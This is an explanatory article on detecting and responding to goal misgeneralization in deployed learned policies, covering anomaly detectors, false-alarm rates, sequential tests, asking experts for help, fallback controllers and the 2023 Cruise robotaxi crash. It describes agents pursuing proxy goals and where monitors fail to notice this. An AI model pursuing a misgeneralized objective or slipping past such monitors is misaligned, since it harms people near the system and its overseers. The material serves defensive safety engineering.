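In tests by Mittag and colleagues, the prediction-error detector had the best AUROC of the eight detectors, but its average delay in raising an alarm across all nine faults was 272 steps, compared with 49 for window statistics. Its threshold was the highest score in a separate set of normal data, so faulty steps often scored above comparable normal ones without reaching it. When a detector raised no alarm, Mittag and colleagues recorded a delay of 334 steps, the time left in the flight. The delay listed for the last fault in the table therefore means that the prediction-error detector effectively never raised an alarm for that fault.

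Small faults are harder to detect. The prediction-error detector had an AUROC of 0.608 when movements were 15% larger than normal and 0.927 when they were 120% larger.

The benchmark also exposed a flaw in the common practice of testing detectors by comparing their scores before and after a fault begins, since scores can change during a flight even without a fault. One detector, which measures how quickly similar flights diverge, had an AUROC of 0.901 on this test. But it also distinguished later steps from earlier ones in fault-free flights, with an AUROC of 0.812. When the researchers compared faulty and normal flights at the same steps, its average AUROC was only 0.539. Engineers buying a detector therefore need to know which comparison its supplier used.

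These results come from one policy in one simple game, and other detectors might perform best in other settings. None of the nine faults gave the policy an incentive to pursue a different goal, so the benchmark is little evidence of how well the same detectors would find an objective shift. The fault that depends on the action is the closest warning that they could miss one, because in both cases each state can look ordinary by itself.

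### False alarms when unfamiliar states are rare

A false-alarm rate that looks tolerable in a benchmark can make a monitor useless in service. At a threshold that catches 95% of faulty steps, the prediction-error detector had an average false-alarm rate of 37.8%. Suppose the delivery robot had a detector this good, and 10 of every 10,000 states it met were unfamiliar:

| | Unfamiliar states | Familiar states |
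|---|---|---|
| Number | 10 | 9,990 |
| Share that trigger an alarm | 95% | 37.8% |
| Expected alarms | 9.5 | 3,776 |

Only about one alarm in 400 would be real. If the robot checked its state once a second and each alarm took an operator 20 seconds, a single robot would keep nearly eight operators busy. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.095%, some 400 times lower.

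Requiring several alarms in a row helps if unfamiliar states last long enough. If errors at successive steps were independent, waiting for five consecutive alarms would reduce the false-alarm rate to 0.8% and the detection rate to 77%. But successive states are usually similar, so errors tend to cluster, and the real improvement would be smaller.

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on the response. Responding is worthwhile when the share of real alarms, multiplied by the harm that the response would prevent, exceeds the harm that the response itself causes, such as delay. With one real alarm in 400, a response that takes two seconds must prevent harm worth at least 13 minutes of delay when the alarm is real. A response that takes a minute must prevent harm worth more than six and a half hours. A robot can therefore use a lower threshold for slowing down than for calling an operator.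 That lower threshold can still be too low, since at an alarm rate of 37.8% the robot would spend more than a third of its time at reduced speed.

### What a detection guarantee guarantees

*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector with a guaranteed detection rate. Five neural networks learn to reconstruct each new state given the previous one, and they do this poorly for transitions that were rare in training. For a guaranteed detection rate of 95%, the threshold is the 5th percentile of the reconstruction errors collected during a further period of familiar operation. The detector raises an alarm when the errors of all five networks reach this threshold.

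The threshold is so low that 95% of the errors on familiar transitions also exceed it. If the five networks' errors were independent, all five would exceed it on 77% of familiar transitions. Networks trained on the same data probably make correlated errors, which would push the rate towards 95%. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing a high detection rate brings a high false-alarm rate, and they use several networks to reduce false alarms. But requiring all five to agree can also lower the detection rate.

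The guarantee also assumes that unfamiliar transitions produce errors at least as large as familiar ones do. The calibration can't check this because it sets the threshold using only errors from familiar transitions. Without the assumption, those errors show only how often familiar transitions cause an alarm. An unfamiliar transition that the networks happen to reconstruct well would go undetected.

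The detector did well in tests that didn't depend on the guarantee. Across four simulated control tasks, its overall AUROC ranged from 0.759 to 0.875, and it beat four earlier detectors on every task. Engineers could instead use the same calibration to limit false alarms, by setting the threshold at the 99.9th percentile of familiar errors. About 0.1% of familiar transitions would then cause an alarm in each network, as long as conditions in service resembled those during calibration. Engineers would have to measure the detection rate separately, on the distinguishing situations they built for testing.

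### Alarms on logged weights

A system with a weight generator offers a more direct signal, because software can log the weights at every step. Alarms for sudden jumps and for slow drift are both useful.

*DEEDEE*, a detector that Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, designed for a system's observations, could serve for jumps. For each variable, it computes the average over a moving window and the similarity between the latest value and the earlier ones:

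similarity = s · exp(−d/σ²),

where d is the sum of the squared differences, and s and σ set the scale. A standard anomaly-detection algorithm then compares these two numbers with those from training. On the researchers' tests, this was about five percentage points more accurate on average than strong existing detectors, and it needed about 600 times less computation than a method that extracts 794 features from each window.

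The robot whose rain sensor always read zero in training might have successive safety weights of 0.50, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.50. With s = 1 and σ² = 0.1, a next value of 0.50 gives a similarity of 0.998. If sudden rain instead drives the weight down to 0.018, the similarity falls to about 0.0001. This drop would be obvious in a log, but the robot has already changed its choice by then, so the alarm has to take effect before the robot carries out the action.

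Detecting slow drift requires a cumulative sum. Suppose the safety weight starts at 0.50 and falls by 0.01 per step, which is too small a change to trigger an alarm for sudden jumps. Let e be the shortfall below 0.50, which averages zero in normal operation. At each step, the cumulative sum adds e minus an allowance of 0.02, and the alarm threshold is 0.20. In the rain example, the robot switches from the safer action B to action A when the weight falls below 0.444.

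| Step | Safety weight | Running total | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.00 | B |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.03 | B |
| 6 | 0.44 | 0.10 | A |
| 8 | 0.42 | 0.21, alarm | A |

The alarm sounds two steps after the robot's choice changes. A lower threshold would make it sound earlier but cause more false alarms. Logging how close the weights are to the point where the action changes would be better. An alarm set to trigger within 0.02 of that point would sound at step 4, while the robot was still choosing B.

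A generator is supposed to change its weights, for example by raising the energy weight when the battery runs low, so an alarm on every large change would mostly go off during normal operation. The engineer can instead predict the weights from similar states in training and monitor the difference between the predicted and actual weights. This also catches a weight that fails to change when it should, such as a speed weight that stays high while a crowd gathers. If training contained no similar states, no sound prediction is possible, and that should itself trigger an alarm. If the software clips a weight to a fixed range, as DoorDash's dispatch system does, the share of time the weight spends at its limit is also worth logging.

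### Monitoring choices when there are no weights

For a policy without a weight generator, the nearest equivalent is a running test of which goal explains its choices. Aljaafari and colleagues describe Abraham Wald's sequential test, which compares two hypotheses as data arrive. After each observation, the software multiplies the odds of the second hypothesis by how many times more likely the observation is under that hypothesis than under the first. It stops when the odds cross an upper or lower limit, set by the error rates the engineer will accept.

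In the earlier test, where the delivery robot met crowds with a low battery, it had an 18% chance of cutting through with its intended weights and an 86% chance with the weights on charge and distance swapped. Each cut-through therefore multiplies the odds of swapped weights by about 4.7, and each detour multiplies them by about 0.17. For a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing a real swap, the alarm should trigger when the odds rise above roughly 95, and the test should accept the intended weights when they fall below roughly 0.05. Three cut-throughs in a row raise the odds to about 105 and trigger the alarm, while two detours in a row are enough to accept the intended weights.

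This test concerns the objective itself, unlike a novelty detector. But it works only for rival goals that somebody has listed, and the robot must drive into three crowds first. If a hundred robots run the same frozen policy, engineers can pool the robots' choices and gather the three cases from the whole fleet. They can also query the policy about states it hasn't reached, using software that copies the current observation, lowers the battery reading, and records which action the policy would choose, without carrying it out. If the policy has a memory, the software must copy that too, and the altered observation may still be unrealistic.

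If engineers already know that the goals lead to different actions when the system meets a crowd while its battery is low, the simplest monitor is a rule that reports any crowd above a set density when the charge is below a set level. The rule will miss proxies that nobody listed, but its false alarms are few and easy to understand.

### Asking for help

An alarm may prompt the system to ask a person, or a more capable program, what to do. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in the game CoinRun. The researchers trained one agent with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, and another, the expert, with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels in which the coin had been moved, and could ask the expert for an action at any step.

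In the first set of tests, the agent asked for help when it was unsure what to do, for example when its most probable action had a low probability. The researchers took their thresholds from the training levels. If 20% of training steps fell below a threshold, the agent also asked at close to 20% of steps in the new levels, so by this measure it was no less certain with the coin in the wrong place.

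Asking for help still improved the agent's results, even when it asked rarely, but it asked at the wrong time. It seldom asked when it came to the coin and asked most often at the far wall, after it had run past the coin and the level had not ended. A delivery robot making the same mistake would call an operator after driving through the crowd.

Trinh and colleagues next used an anomaly detector on the agent's observations. It was barely better than the measures of uncertainty when applied to the screen image, perhaps because the coin occupies so few pixels, but clearly better when applied to the agent's internal representation of the image. However, an agent that asked at random, with a fixed probability at each step, did about as well as the anomaly detectors and significantly better than the measures of uncertainty. Random requests are spread over the whole level, so some come before the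 mistake. Any proposed detector should therefore have to outperform random requests made at the same rate.

To see how much better the timing could be, the researchers trained two controllers in the new levels to decide when to ask. A real developer couldn't do this, since the new situations would be unknown. Both controllers far outperformed every other method. The one that received the screen image asked at 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other, which received only the first agent's internal representation, asked more often without the coin (13.4%) than with it (6.1%). It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often lay.

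The most likely explanation is that the agent's representation doesn't include the coin. A monitor that relies on a policy's internal activity can miss whatever the policy doesn't represent. The monitor therefore needs its own source of information about whatever the intended goal depends on, such as a separately trained system that locates people.

### What each request costs

Trinh and colleagues didn't put a price on help. They compared methods by the percentage of steps at which the agent asked. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, build the cost into the reward. At each step, a coordination policy gives control to either the agent or the expert, and it can take control back later. A step under the expert's control earns

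R(s, a) − α · R̄,

where R(s, a) is the ordinary reward, R̄ is the expert's average reward per step, and α is a number from 0 to 1 that sets the price of help. If α is 1 and the expert does everything, the total comes to about zero.

Suppose an expert takes 50 steps to reach a coin worth 10 points, so R̄ is 0.2 points per step. With α at 0.5, each step of help deducts 0.1 points. Ten steps of help deduct 1 point, so they are worthwhile if they raise the chance of getting the coin by more than 10 percentage points. The right α differs between a warehouse with an idle supervisor and a fleet with one operator for fifty robots, so Danesh and colleagues score each method over a range of α values.

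One comparison covered 23 methods in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot manipulation, and involved training more than 2,600 coordination policies. No method was consistently the best, and all performed substantially worse than a policy trained with access to the test conditions. An engineer can't yet pick a method from the literature and assume it will suit a new system.

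Choosing among candidate policies before deployment is difficult because the expert isn't available in training. Danesh and colleagues therefore simulate the situation, using the fully trained agent as the expert and a weaker copy, trained on fewer tasks, as the agent that needs help. The simulation worked well enough that the choice among candidates was not the main limit on performance. But the method requires an estimate of how badly the agent will do in the new conditions, and nobody has that estimate for an unforeseen state.

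An expert who gives only the next action also leaves the uncertainty about the objective unresolved. If a worst-case planner instead asks about an uncertain weight, the answer resolves that trade-off in every later state where it appears.

### Stopping or handing over control

Many situations leave no time to ask. In the lander tests, window statistics had an average delay of 49 steps. At ten steps per second, that is 4.9 seconds, during which a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels more than 7 metres. With a delay of 272 steps, it travels 41 metres in 27 seconds. Whatever takes over must be able to act safely from where the system is when the alarm sounds, which may be well past where the trouble began.

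Stopping is the simplest response, and it usually works well for a delivery robot on a wide pavement. It is a worse choice on a level crossing or in the doorway of a burning building, and a van at speed can't stop immediately. Before relying on a stop, engineers should list the places where it would do harm and check whether the system can recognise them.

A fallback controller can do more than stop the system. It might follow a short list of rules, such as keeping two metres from anything that moves and returning to the last open area. Because it is simple, engineers can check it much more thoroughly than a neural network. But that check is of little use if the fallback depends on the same perception network as the main policy. If the network misclassifies a crouching child as a bag, both controllers will treat the child as a bag. A distance sensor with its own wiring is a better input for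 the fallback.

Control also has to return to the main policy at some point. If it returns as soon as the score drops below the alarm threshold, the two controllers can alternate rapidly when the score is near the threshold, which may make the system unstable. Engineers can require the score to stay well below the threshold for some time before control returns, or leave the decision to an operator.

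Another option keeps the main controller running. *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (2026) describes a system that controls movement from camera images and classes each state as either normal or a known kind of shift. For each known kind of shift, a small additional network adds a correction to the main controller's action. It adds nothing in states classed as normal, so ordinary behaviour is unchanged. This suits recurring problems such as glare or a worn wheel, but each correction is learned for only one kind of shift, and a state assigned to the wrong kind will get the wrong correction.

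### A fallback that made things worse

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her at 18.6 miles per hour and stopped with her underneath. It then moved again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

The taxi was carrying out a response that its designers had chosen in advance, so this was not a learned objective shift. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software was designed to reduce safety risks and disruption after a collision. It would pull out of traffic in many cases and stay put in others, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The case matters here because a fallback controller is also a response chosen in advance, and the taxi encountered a state that its designers hadn't foreseen.

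The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the sequence in an analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator. Just before the impact, the pedestrian was so low and close that the vehicle's body hid most of her from its laser sensors. The software wrongly inferred that she was at the side of the car. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side collision called for pulling over to the outermost lane. The taxi was already in that lane, but it moved anyway because its map had the edge of the lane wrong. Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed.

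*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) calculates from the same material that the taxi stood still for only about a twentieth of a second. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the taxi was already pulling over. If it had waited a few seconds, they would have had a chance to keep it still. Koopman argues that after a collision a vehicle shouldn't move until it has established where every nearby pedestrian is, including anyone underneath. Manoeuvres like pulling over aim for a stopped state that the industry calls a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman points out that the term doesn't guarantee that the risk is minimal.

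The fallback traded off clearing the road against the danger of moving after a crash. Koopman suspects that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic influenced its design. Engineers should therefore examine a fallback as they would any other objective, by asking which trade-offs it makes and which inputs could trigger the wrong action. If an error in one input can make the vehicle drive on when it should stay still, the fallback should require a second, independent input before the vehicle moves.

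One independent check did help. The trapped pedestrian made a wheel slip, and the car stopped because its software detected that the wheels' rotations no longer matched. According to Koopman, the taxi might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. The check didn't depend on recognising a person, so it still worked when the software failed to recognise one.

Road testing alone was unlikely to reveal the flaw. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur for the same reason once every 10 million to 100 million miles, and its vehicles had driven a little over 5 million. By the rule of three, ruling out even the higher rate, one per 10 million miles, at 95% confidence takes about 30 million miles without such a collision. A simulation that placed a person in front of, beside and beneath the car could have tested the response directly, but only if someone had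 thought to include the position beneath the car.

### After the first confirmed case

Because every copy of a system shares its flaws, when one copy does something its designers would reject, the others will probably do the same in a similar state. Cruise nevertheless kept its fleet on the road after the collision. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company paused driverless operation everywhere two days later. It then recalled the software in 950 vehicles, with an update that it said would have kept the taxi stationary. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the US road-safety regulator's investigation, notes that Cruise has since ceased operations.

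Information also moved slowly inside the company. Remote staff had access to live video and sound within seconds, but the news that the taxi had dragged the pedestrian didn't reach the company's incident channel until more than six hours later. Koopman recommends scripting and practising these handovers in advance, and pausing the fleet after a serious event.

For a learned policy, the operator should first keep every copy out of the kind of state where the shift occurred, or have the fallback take over there. The logs should include the raw sensor readings, the weights if there are any, the action chosen and the alternatives, so that engineers can replay the case. They can then compute the reward for what the system did to tell whether the reward or the goal was wrong. After correcting the reward or adding the situation to the training data, they need to test the new policy on fresh states,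 including some where the old policy behaved well, since retraining can change behavior there too.
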